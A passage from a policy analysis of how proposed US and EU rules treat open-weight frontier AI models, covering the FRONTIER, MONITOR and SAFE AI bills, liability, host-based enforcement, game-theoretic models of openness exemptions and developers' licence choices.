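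The best-documented bill is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification among the draft's requirements. The version introduced in July (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers by size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no exemption for open models.

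Every developer above the compute threshold would have to publish a transparency report on deployment. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess their risk controls continuously. Meta would easily reach the highest tier, while a small open laboratory might have only the basic duties even if its model were just as capable.

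The bill, like SB 53, counts supplying a model for copying or modification as deployment. It also lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. If a company sold hosted access to a model in March and published the weights in September, it would have to publish a new transparency report in September, even though the model had not changed. This is sensible for staged releases, because the March report could rely on filters and account checks that no longer protect anyone once people can download the model.

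The bill's security duty covers only "nonpublic" weights, so developers wouldn't have to protect weights they had already released. Its definition of a critical safety incident is harder to apply to open models, because it includes any unauthorised modification of a model's weights. If an open licence forbids users to remove safeguards, each user who removes them may cause an incident that the developer has to report when it finds out. A developer with a more permissive licence wouldn't have to report the same change, although it would be just as dangerous.

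The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer could defend a release by pointing to a textbook, but not by showing that an earlier open model already gave the same answer. The marginal-risk test, by contrast, counts other open models. The bill's exception for foundation models stops developers from using a competitor's careless release to justify their own, but it may also block a release that adds almost no danger.

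The bill is also unclear about when someone who modifies a model becomes a frontier developer. Its 10^26 threshold includes compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The bill more plausibly covers only those who themselves trained a model with that much compute, since otherwise a student who fine-tuned such a model on a rented chip would be a frontier developer. But it is less explicit about this than SB 1047. The bill requires the new under secretary of commerce in charge to define substantial modifications in more detail.

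If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use by the developer. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

For an open model, such an order would need to come before publication. Afterwards, the developer could close its own service and take down its download page, but other companies could keep running and sharing the model. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this procedure would be the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Because the orders restrict what a developer does, the July version seems to leave federal officials with no emergency power over independent hosts.

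Trahan later revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as the least prescriptive of three serious federal proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have blocked new state duties in the areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover, but the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws.

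### MONITOR, SAFE AI and the future of open release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer of open models could meet that requirement, since it applies before publication. But approval of an open model would in effect be permanent, whereas the regulator could presumably withdraw its approval of a closed one if new dangers appeared.

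Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the proposals. It is a discussion draft from three House members, including one Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

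These rules would not necessarily end open release of frontier models, because the powers that Hashim and colleagues describe do not include a ban on publishing weights. A developer could let evaluators test the model, meet the standards and then publish. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs to frontier development. Those limits would affect both open and closed developers, because they concern how a company builds a model.

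Another phrase, which would let CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", could cause more trouble. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to prevent fully automated AI research. An open developer could comply with that in its own laboratory, but not if CAISI applied the requirement to every copy of a released model. The safety standards carry the same risk. Open release would remain possible under a standard that measured how dangerous the weights are, but not under one that required the developer to be able to withdraw the model.

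The objection is strongest against the liability rule. In an invented example, each company running a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an accident in which the model causes $50 million of damage to someone else, so the expected damage is $500 per company a year. A closed developer could add this to its price, and could suspend the service after the first accident. If 20,000 companies ran downloaded copies of an open model, its developer would face expected claims of $10 million a year, with no customers to charge and no way to stop the next accident. This difference between the two developers would exist at any level of risk.

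An open developer's liability would depend on whose intention counted. If a criminal used a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the criminal would have intended the attack but the developer would not. If the law covered only actions that the user did not intend, the developer would be liable only when the model itself went wrong. The developer would also need to know whether it was liable for copies that others had fine-tuned. Congress could keep open release possible by limiting liability to faults already present in the published version, but developers and modifiers would then argue in court about who had caused the fault.

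Broad liability for every copy would probably make open release unattractive to any company with assets to lose, though the draft would not necessarily end it.

The draft's timing may be a bigger problem for safety. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would not begin for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. UK AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that gap holds, open models would match the hacking ability of the closed models available when the law passed, and would do so 11 to 14 months before those measures began. The government could later impose new duties on closed models still in service, but it could not recall open models published in the meantime.

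### Modifiers and companies that deploy the model

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert proposes dividing duties according to who controls what. Developers would be responsible for testing and the decision to release, hosts for showing where a model came from and whether its files are intact, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers need licences, and bars can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later causes harm.

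After a model is released, the company that deploys it has the most useful controls. It can keep logs, restrict which data and tools the model can reach, require a person to approve risky actions, and switch the system off. Duties on deployers make the most sense for preventing accidents. A hospital, for example, has its own reasons to comply because it doesn't want its AI agent to delete patient records. The duties do little about deliberate misuse, because a criminal running a model at home is also the deployer and will ignore them.

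Moving duties to modifiers has a similar limit. Dean Ball, a policy analyst now at OpenAI, has drafted a federal statute that would treat anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model as the developer of the result. But its transparency duties would apply only to the largest AI developers. If a small modifier took over responsibility for a model, nobody would have to publish the required information about the modified version.

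A compute threshold for modifiers creates a different gap, because removing safeguards takes so little training that it can fall below the threshold. Lawmakers could instead base the duty on what the change does, and require anyone who distributes a version with its safeguards removed to test it first, however little compute they used. Regulators could enforce this against companies and known researchers. An anonymous account on a model repository could ignore it, but the repository could still remove the file.

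### Enforcement through hosts and cloud providers

In an essay for Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy argues for testing both open and closed models and enforcing the tests through the companies that host them. It would be illegal to offer a model that failed, and the government would apply the ban to platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argues that people would normally need such a platform to download the weights or a cloud company to run them.

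MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that governments also outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, although some people break those laws. He argues that a ban would drive dangerous models underground and make them less attractive to ordinary users, even if a few copies survived.

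Enforcement through hosts is better suited to widespread cybercrime than to the rare catastrophe that most worries supporters of stricter rules. The attacks that Britain's NCSC described in November 2026 relied on cheap, convenient tools and familiar weaknesses. Making an open model harder to find and run could discourage some of those attackers or raise their costs. But a group planning a biological attack needs only one working copy and may be willing to spend months looking for it.

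It would also work better against some services than others. Repository operators know which files they offer, and companies that sell ready-made access to open models know which models they are running, so both could remove a banned model quickly. A repository can recognise further uploads of the same file by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so finding altered copies would take closer inspection.

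Cloud companies that rent out bare machines have a harder task, because they normally don't look at what customers load onto the machines. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers, keep records about them and be able to shut down the machines they used to train or run models. These duties would have applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model.

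Running an existing model takes far less. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would fit in the memory of about 20 chips with 141 gigabytes each. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, training a model at the bill's threshold on them would take

10^26 ÷ (20 × 10^15) = 5 × 10^9 seconds,

or nearly 160 years. A customer renting those chips to run Kimi K3 would not have triggered the identity check. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but cloud companies would then have to check many ordinary businesses. To find out which model a customer was running, they might also have to inspect private data, and privacy is one of the main reasons why hospitals and banks choose open models.

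Developers can also bypass American hosts. Mistral released Mixtral through BitTorrent, which doesn't need a central website, and Chinese developers can use Chinese repositories such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Smaller models can run on personal computers, where cloud companies can't shut them down.

MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach foreign data centres, AI companies and customers. He proposes international cooperation, particularly with China. He points out that the two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scams, and he thinks they could also cooperate on narrow, technical AI risks. Making safety tests a condition of access to the American market would give the United States something to bargain with. Without such cooperation, a US ban would stop an American developer from publishing a model, but would mainly just reduce American companies'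 use of a foreign one.

That favours checking models when they are published. A repository could refuse to list a new frontier model until the developer supplied test results, which would cost little and not require searching anyone's files. Developers could still avoid the check by publishing elsewhere, but a company that wants customers to build on its model usually wants it on the sites they already use.

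### When to drop, replace or move a duty

A developer that chooses to publish a model's weights cannot afterwards shut down other people's copies. If the model could cause mass casualties, that choice is a poor reason to exempt the developer from a shutdown duty. But requiring a shutdown switch for a model with no dangerous capabilities would prevent a useful release and protect nobody. So the difficulty of complying doesn't by itself justify an exemption, and lawmakers also need to consider why the duty exists.

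Some duties lose their purpose once a developer publishes a model's weights. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require security only for unreleased or nonpublic weights, because published weights don't need protection from theft. Dropping the duty for published weights therefore does not reduce safety.

A shutdown duty limits the damage after release if testers missed something. Lawmakers could instead require more work before release. The developer could have to test versions of the model without safeguards, and to offer the model as a hosted service for a fixed period before publishing the weights, as Z.AI did voluntarily with GLM-5.3. Neither measure is as good as being able to withdraw the model. That weakness supports the lower danger threshold that Tse and colleagues propose for open models.

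Incident reporting is easier to adapt. The developer of an open model cannot watch every copy, but it can give users and researchers an address for reporting problems, pass serious reports to the authorities, and publish warnings and corrected weights. Companies that deploy the model can keep logs. The EU's duty to report serious incidents, which applies to open models above 10^25 FLOP, would be workable if the Commission judged developers on these measures and not on incidents they could not have discovered.

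Moving a duty to another party works only if that party has both the control to carry it out and a reason to do so. Hospitals and software companies have both, but a criminal with a private copy has only the control, and nobody can make up for the missing reason after release. Buytaert would therefore let a government block publication, but only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached that point, though he expected one eventually would.

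A government can gather that evidence only if somebody tests the model first, and open developers can do this as well as closed ones. The difficulty of complying is therefore a good reason to change duties that apply after release, but it does not justify an exemption from testing before release, like the one American officials presented in August 2026.

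## How an exemption changes a developer's choice: a formal model

An exemption makes AI more open only if it leads some developer to publish weights it would otherwise have kept private. Economists study such choices with games, which are mathematical descriptions of who decides what, in which order, and what each party earns. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built a game around exemptions like the one in the EU's AI Act. They presented their paper, *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

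### The players and what they earn

The game has two companies. A developer has already trained a general-purpose model, and a specialist may adapt it for a particular use, such as reading medical scans. Four steps follow:

1. A regulator announces how open a model must be to escape certain duties, and what those duties cost.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer decides how open to make the model.
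4. The specialist decides whether to use the model and how much to improve it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | Openness, from 0 to 1. Just above 0 is a fully closed model that customers reach through a hosted service, and 1 is a model with every component public and no restrictions on use. Exactly 0 means no release. |
| α₀ | Performance of the developer's model, fixed before the game starts |
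| α₁ | Performance after the specialist's improvements, which also equals the revenue from the final product |
| δ | The developer's share of revenue if the model is fully closed |
| ε | The developer's gain in reputation from openness, per unit of revenue |
| c | Cost of running the model, per unit of performance |
| θ | The openness threshold for the exemption |
| p | What the duties cost a developer below the threshold |

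The developer earns

[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − c(1 − ω)α₁ − p,

but pays p only if ω is below θ. The specialist earns

[1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cωα₁.

As the developer opens the model, it gives up revenue and gains some reputation. It also pays α₀ω to document the model, release it and manage its safety risks, so a better model costs more to open. It spends less on hosting, because the specialist runs more of the model.

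The specialist keeps more of the revenue from an open model and can improve it more cheaply. Dividing the improvement cost by ω, the model's degree of openness, makes an almost closed model prohibitively expensive to improve. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

### How much the specialist improves the model

The specialist moves last, so the solution starts there. One more unit of performance brings it 1 − δ(1 − ω) in revenue. The same unit adds cω to its running costs and 2(α₁ − α₀)/ω to its improvement costs. The specialist stops improving the model when the extra revenue equals the extra cost:

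1 − δ(1 − ω) = cω + 2(α₁ − α₀)/ω.

Solving for α₁ gives the specialist's best response:

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2.

At a given level of openness, the specialist adds the same amount whatever the value of α₀, so the proportional gain is much larger for a weak model than for a strong one.

Qiu and colleagues add that the specialist takes part only if ω ≤ (1 − δ)/(c − δ). This condition applies only when the running cost c is greater than the developer's share δ. When c is smaller than δ, as in all the examples below, the inequality changes direction and the specialist always takes part.

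### When opening pays

The developer now compares two options. If it stays almost fully closed, it earns (δ − c)α₁ − p. If it opens the model just enough to qualify, it avoids p and earns

[εθ + δ(1 − θ)]α₁ − α₀θ − c(1 − θ)α₁.

Setting the two equal gives the published condition for indifference:

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

The developer opens the model only if the cost is above this level. The level is higher if the threshold is strict, if the developer takes a large share of the revenue or if the model is already good. It is lower if openness greatly improves the developer's reputation.

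The published condition uses the same α₁ for both options, but α₁ should equal α₀ on the closed side because the specialist cannot afford to improve a fully closed model. As published, the closed payoff includes revenue from improvements that happen only if the developer opens the model. Comparing the payoffs directly lowers the necessary cost by (δ − c)(α₁ − α₀).

### A weak model and a strong one

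Suppose the developer's share is δ = 0.5, the reputation gain is ε = 0.1 and the running cost is c = 0.01. A weak model has α₀ = 0.1 and the threshold is θ = 0.5. If the developer meets the threshold, the specialist improves the model to

α₁ = 0.1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.005)/2 = 0.286.

The developer then earns 0.3 × 0.286 − 0.05 − 0.005 × 0.286 = 0.034. With a closed model, it would earn 0.49 × 0.1 − p = 0.049 − p. Opening the model therefore earns more once p exceeds about 0.049 − 0.034 = 0.015.

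The same calculation for a strong model, with α₀ = 1, gives very different results.

| | Weak model, θ = 0.5 | Strong model, θ = 0.5 | Strong model, θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance if opened, α₁ | 0.286 | 1.186 | 1.060 |
| Developer's payoff if closed, before p | 0.049 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Developer's payoff if opened | 0.034 | −0.150 | 0.237 |
| Cost p at which it opens | 0.015 | Never opens; withdraws above 0.49 | 0.253 |
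| Cost p in the published condition | 0.106 | 0.731 | 0.283 |

At θ = 0.5, the strong model's developer would lose money by opening, mainly because release alone costs it 0.5. It keeps the model closed and pays p if p is at most 0.49, and offers no model if p is higher. A stricter definition of openness can thus leave the public with less than a looser one would. With these values, the strong model's developer would never meet a threshold above about 0.38, whatever the duties cost.

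The published condition gives a cost threshold for opening that is close to the one from the direct comparison for the strong model at θ = 0.2, but seven times too high for the weak one. This error would change the prediction, because a closed weak model earns nothing once the cost p reaches 0.049. A developer that opened its model only at a cost of 0.106, as the published condition implies, would withdraw before the cost got that high.

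### How large a saving that is

The units are arbitrary, but the costs can be compared with revenue. A closed developer with the weak model has revenue of 0.05, so a cost of 0.015 is about 29% of its revenue. The developer with the strong model has revenue of 0.5 and opens the model only once the cost reaches about half of that, even at the lower threshold.

The duties that governments now waive probably cost much less. If a closed model sells steadily for a year, the American testing framework's 30-day review would cost its developer about 8% of the year's revenue. For the strong model, that is 0.04, a sixth of what it would take to make the developer open it. The EU's documentation duties would presumably cost a large developer even less.

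These conclusions depend on the reputation gain, ε, which Qiu and colleagues chose for illustration and did not estimate. If ε were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the weak model's developer would choose an openness of about 0.36 without any exemption, and a cost of less than 0.001 would move it to 0.5. A modest exemption is therefore most likely to influence developers who already lean towards openness. It may lead them to add documentation or loosen a licence rather than open a closed model.

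### Three outcomes when the companies bargain

With a fixed revenue share, the weak model's developer always loses by opening. Its payoff falls from 0.049 to 0.034, while the specialist's rises from 0.050 to 0.144. In the main results of Qiu and colleagues' paper, the two companies instead bargain over the share, δ, after they learn the rules. In the main version, they choose the share that maximizes the product of their payoffs, which is the standard Nash bargaining solution. The rule then has one of three effects.

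Both companies can gain from regulation if the original model is weak. In an example with α₀ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.05, without regulation they split the revenue almost equally, keep the model closed and earn about 0.048 each. Under regulation with a threshold of 0.6 and a cost of 0.05, the developer opens the model and gets a share of δ = 0.97. The developer then earns 0.058 and the specialist earns 0.109.

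They can't reach that bargain on their own because the developer would break it. Once it had a 97% share, the developer would earn 0.092 by keeping the model closed, and the specialist would get only 0.003. A specialist that foresaw this would not agree to the share. The cost of 0.05 cuts the payoff from staying closed to 0.042, so the developer can credibly promise to open the model. In this case, this effect matters more than the saving itself.

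If the original model is strong, a threshold the developer is willing to meet mostly moves value to the specialist. The developer loses revenue it could have earned from a closed model, while the specialist improves the model more and keeps more of the proceeds. In the example with a fixed share and θ = 0.2, the specialist gains 0.116 and the developer loses 0.253, so together they are worse off than with no rule.

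In the third outcome, the regulation adds cost without making the model more open. If the threshold is too strict relative to the cost of not meeting it, the developer keeps the model closed and pays that cost. The specialist also loses, because the developer bargains for a larger share. If both the threshold and the cost are too high, the developer withdraws.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators should adjust the rules as models improve. An exemption that benefits everyone when models are weak may later only redistribute revenue, and after further improvement it may have no effect on what developers release.

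### What a ceiling changes

In the game, any model can earn the exemption by being open enough. But the EU's exemption has a ceiling, and a developer whose model is above it incurs p whether or not it opens the model, so p doesn't affect that choice.

With θ = 0.2 and p = 0.3, and no ceiling, the developer of the strong model earns 0.237 by opening it and 0.190 by keeping it closed, so it opens the model. If the model is above a ceiling, opening it would earn the developer 0.237 − 0.3 = −0.063, so the developer keeps it closed. With p = 0.1, the developer would keep the model closed even without a ceiling. A ceiling therefore reduces openness only if the waived duties are expensive enough to affect the choice of a strong model's developer. On these figures, paperwork is not expensive enough to do so.

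A ceiling can also make developers train weaker models. Suppose p is 0.02, θ is 0.5 and the ceiling lies just above α₀ = 0.1. A developer could train a slightly better model with α₀ = 0.11, but above the ceiling it would earn at most 0.49 × 0.11 − 0.02 = 0.0339. It would earn more, 0.0344, by stopping at 0.1 and opening the model. The game cannot predict this response because it fixes α₀ in advance. In the EU, where the ceiling depends on training compute, a developer could stop just short of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that wanted to compete at the frontier would gain little from doing so.

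### One number for openness

The game ranks every model on a single scale, but the AI Act's test has several separate conditions. A permissive licence cannot make up for missing weights, and detailed information about training data cannot make up for a ban on commercial use.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, had to build such a scale to study real models. They gave each model 0, 0.5 or 1 for its weights, licence, data disclosure, architecture, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running it independently, then averaged the scores. If two models matched on everything else, one with 0 for its licence and 1 for data disclosure would get the same average as one with 1 for its licence and 0 for data disclosure. The EU could exempt only the second model.

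The single scale also combines effects that a developer can separate. In the game, greater openness automatically reduces the developer's share of the revenue. A real developer can publish the weights and still sell a hosted version, as the EU's monetisation test allows. The revenue from that version would lower the cost at which the developer chooses to open the model. Publishing the training data as well might expose the developer to copyright claims without making the model easier to adapt.

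### Harm to other people

Qiu and colleagues assume that more openness and better performance are generally good, but acknowledge that a regulator must also consider safety. In the weak-model example with a fixed share, opening the model raises the two companies' combined payoff by 0.079. If the release caused more than 0.079 of expected harm to others, society would be worse off overall.

The game also treats p only as a cost. If p pays for a safety test that would have caught a dangerous capability, waiving the test saves the developer money but leaves everyone else at greater risk. The calculation can therefore show that an exemption makes developers publish more, but it can't show whether they should.

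In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari studied a similar game in which the companies invest in safety as well as performance. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety, rather than an openness threshold, for the developer, the specialist or both. A weak minimum for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

A simplified version with invented figures shows why. The revenue share is fixed, and each unit of safety in the final product brings each company 1 unit of revenue. Each company pays half the square of the amount of safety it adds.

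| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.8 for the final product | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| 1.2 for the developer's model and 2.5 for the final product | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.78 | 1.66 |

If regulators set a minimum safety level only for the final product, the developer can stop investing in safety because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. With suitable minimums for both companies, the product is safer and both earn more than they would without regulation, because each can rely on the other to invest.

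This is a reason for caution about exempting open developers while keeping duties on the companies that deploy their models. But the mechanism depends on the developer investing in safety because it shares the specialist's revenue. Many open developers receive little or none of that revenue, so they may have had less reason to invest even before any exemption.

### Several developers

In Qiu and colleagues' analysis, the specialist can use one developer's model or none. Real specialists can choose among many, which weakens each developer's bargaining position and lowers its share, δ. A lower share makes closed models less profitable, but does not necessarily lead developers to open them. If δ fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in the weak-model example, the developer would lose money by opening at θ = 0.5, and would withdraw once p exceeded 0.019.

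*Navigating the Deployment Dilemma and Innovation Paradox* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) models competition between a closed developer and an open-source community that gives its model away. A deployer chooses between paying for the closed model and running the open one on its own hardware. If the community only follows the closed developer, with its model's performance at a fixed level relative to the closed model's, the deployer always chooses the closed model. The deployer may choose the open one if the community develops a strong model independently.

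This competition can either push the closed developer to improve its model or discourage it from investing. An exemption that produced more open models could therefore speed up or slow down progress at the frontier. Qiu and colleagues' game leaves out both effects because it begins after the developer has trained its model.

### The same cost for every developer

In the game, every closed developer pays the same cost, p. At θ = 0.2, the weak model's developer opens its model once p reaches about 0.003. The strong model's developer does so only at 0.253, 80 times as much, although its closed model earns only ten times the revenue. A single cost would therefore be either trivial for one developer or ruinous for the other. Qiu and colleagues suggest scaling the cost to the model's performance or running costs.

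Real duties already vary somewhat in this way, since a dangerous model needs more testing than a harmless one. p should include only the duties that openness removes, so in the EU it should exclude the copyright policy and the training-data summary. A developer that expects little enforcement would count even the included duties at less than their full cost.

### Releases that affect later business

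The game in Qiu and colleagues' paper ends after the developer releases one AI model. Real developers release a series of models, and economists who include later periods find further reasons for a developer to open a model or keep it closed.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer that faces a new competitor in a second period. Openness makes the developer's model easier to adapt, but also helps its customer switch to the competitor later. As the customer gains experience with the first developer's model, staying with it becomes cheaper.

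The developer's best strategy depends on how valuable that experience is. If it is worth little, the developer opens the model fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. If it is worth more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. If it is worth a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and opens the model further, because heavy early use will keep the customer anyway. Openness can fall and then rise as experience becomes more valuable, a pattern that a one-period game cannot produce.

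Xu and colleagues also find that forcing full openness can leave society worse off. A developer that can no longer keep the customer has no reason to charge the low fee, and the higher fee can reduce early use by more than openness increases it. In their numerical illustration, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. When the strength of learning from experience is 0.26, the customer's early investment in adapting the model falls from 5.4 to 3.1, its later investment rises from 13.6 to 14.1, and total welfare falls by about 3%.

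Under the formulas, total welfare falls for those values only when the strength of learning is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the model covers. At 0.25, the same requirement raises welfare by about 6%. The loss can also disappear if the customer's experience carries over to the competitor's model.

A voluntary exemption is safer than a mandate in this respect. At a learning strength of 0.26, full openness would cut the developer's profit from 9.5 to 7.8, so the developer would turn down an exemption worth less than 1.7 and keep charging the low fee.

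Subsidies can have a similar side effect. Xu and colleagues find that a small subsidy for using models can lead the developer to restrict openness and raise its fee by more than the subsidy. NTIA's proposed subsidies would work differently because they would directly support the release of open models instead of paying for the use of any model.

Jamison and Yu estimated how much the later benefits of openness matter, using data from July 2023 to October 2025 on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. The immediate benefits of openness were less than half of its immediate costs. They argue that companies published anyway because developers who build on an open model generate knowledge that improves the next one. An extra 100 such developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

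In Qiu and colleagues' game, that future benefit would work like a larger ε, making developers more willing to open their models without an exemption. But the estimate is indirect, because Jamison and Yu could not observe the costs of openness and chose cost figures that fitted the companies' decisions. Their sample also left out closed models, so it provides little evidence about developers that chose not to publish at all.

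The same data suggest that openness attracts fewer extra users as model quality rises. Openness increases the estimated adoption of a median-quality model but reduces it for models above about 0.43 on the quality scale, perhaps because few users can run the largest models themselves.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) also finds that companies are less likely to open a model the further it is ahead of its rivals. In its theoretical model, a company opens only models below a certain quality, and medium-sized companies are the most inclined to do so. All three approaches therefore predict that it is hardest to induce companies to open their strongest models. Competition could make them more willing, since a model loses its lead when a rival catches up, and its developer may then open it without any change in the law.

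## What developers have done under the exemptions

If the economic models are right, an exemption should rarely persuade a company to open its strongest model, but it might lead a developer that already favours openness to loosen a licence or publish more documentation. The EU's exemption has applied since August 2025, and American officials presented theirs a year later. Developers' licences and releases can now be used as a rough check on this prediction, though most of them also have a commercial explanation.

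### What an effect would look like

An exemption that changed behaviour could leave several kinds of trace:

- many models just below a compute ceiling and few just above it;
- licences rewritten to meet the legal definition of open source;
- releases that cluster just before a deadline or just after an exemption begins;
- models that developers withhold from one jurisdiction;
- a developer's own statement that a rule decided the matter.

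Such a statement would be the most direct evidence, but companies have reasons to blame regulation for choices they would have made anyway, and little reason to credit an exemption.

Bunching would be easy to measure if developers disclosed their training compute. Many don't, and the reported figures are rough. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.2 × 10^25 and still be within the 30% error that the European Commission accepts. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, activates 42 billion parameters for each token. It would pass the EU ceiling after about

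10^25 ÷ (6 × 42 × 10^9) = 4 × 10^13 tokens,

or 40 trillion. Meta gives the parameter count in its announcement but not the number of training tokens, so an outsider can't tell which side of the ceiling the model is on. Even a real cluster below 10^25 FLOP might have nothing to do with the law, because developers adopt designs that activate few parameters to save money.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts another response, "open-washing", in which a company presents its work as open source to gain the exemption but withholds documentation or parts of the technology, or limits access through sign-up forms and restrictive licences. The paper describes how companies could exploit the AI Act but does not count how many have. Its argument relies partly on the Act's failure to define a free and open-source licence, a gap that the Commission's guidelines mostly filled a month after the paper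 came out.

Research that scores developers' disclosures comes closest to a systematic measure of what they have done under the exemptions. It shows whether they comply with the duties that still apply, but not what they would have released without an exemption.

### Licences before and after the Commission's test

Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* explains that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or limits the number of users.

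Meta's Llama licences fail that test. The Llama 3.1 licence requires a company whose product has more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, which Meta can grant or refuse at its "sole discretion", according to Physea Wiki. This limit alone disqualifies the licence. Companies that distribute the model must also display "Built with Llama", and any model they train from it must have a name that starts with "Llama". The EU test allows attribution requirements, so the display rule is probably acceptable, but the naming rule is debatable.

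The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, kept the user limit. According to the text in ScanCode LicenseDB, it also withholds rights to multimodal Llama 4 models, which process images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. To download the weights, people must provide what the European Open Source AI Index calls a large amount of personal information. The Commission treats such a requirement as monetisation unless the developer needs the data strictly for security.

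| Model | Main licence terms | Would the licence meet the EU test? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta, April 2025) | Permission needed above 700 million monthly users; no multimodal rights for people and companies based in the EU | No |
| Mistral 3 family (Mistral, December 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 (Google, spring 2026) | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy | Probably |
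| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, July 2026) | Separate agreement for large companies that host models for customers | No |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | Excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea | No |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta, October 2026) | "Limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use it for free | Probably not |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work, including commercially.

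Llama 4 is a fairly clean test of how much Meta valued the exemption. The version called Maverick activates 17 billion parameters per token, and Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens. That comes to

6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

well within the range where a qualifying licence brings the exemption. Meta nevertheless kept terms that rule it out. The saving was also distant, since Meta released the model before August 2025 and doesn't have to comply until August 2027.

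Google's Gemma 4 is the model whose licence the exemption is most likely to have influenced. Google released earlier Gemma models under its own terms, which included a list of prohibited uses. The largest dense Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, so its training would pass 10^23 FLOP after about 540 billion tokens and reach the 10^25 FLOP ceiling only after about 54 trillion. The exemption therefore very likely applies to it. But Google already has to write the same kind of documentation for its stronger Gemini models, so documenting Gemma as well would take little extra work.

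Competition explains the change at least as well. DeepSeek had published R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence in January 2025, and Alibaba had published its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 that April. If Google wanted companies to build on Gemma instead, it had reason to offer equally simple terms. Both Chinese releases came before the Commission's guidelines, although the Act had provided for lighter duties for free and open-source licences since 2024.

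Moonshot AI has tightened its licence terms. Its licence for Kimi K2, published in July 2025, required only the largest commercial users to display the model's name. For Kimi K3, according to IntuitionLabs, a company that hosts models as a business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use if it and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million over any 12 months. Companies don't need the agreement for internal use or for use through Moonshot's own products and its certified hosting partners.

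The clause targets the cheap hosts that make it hard for open developers to earn money. Moonshot may have lost nothing in the EU by adding it, because a model as large as Kimi K3 is probably above the ceiling for the open-licence exemption.

Mistral publishes the Mistral 3 family under Apache 2.0, but it releases other models under a licence that IntuitionLabs describes as barring any commercial supply without separate permission. Mistral faces the same law in both cases, so the difference in licensing more likely reflects which models it hopes to sell.

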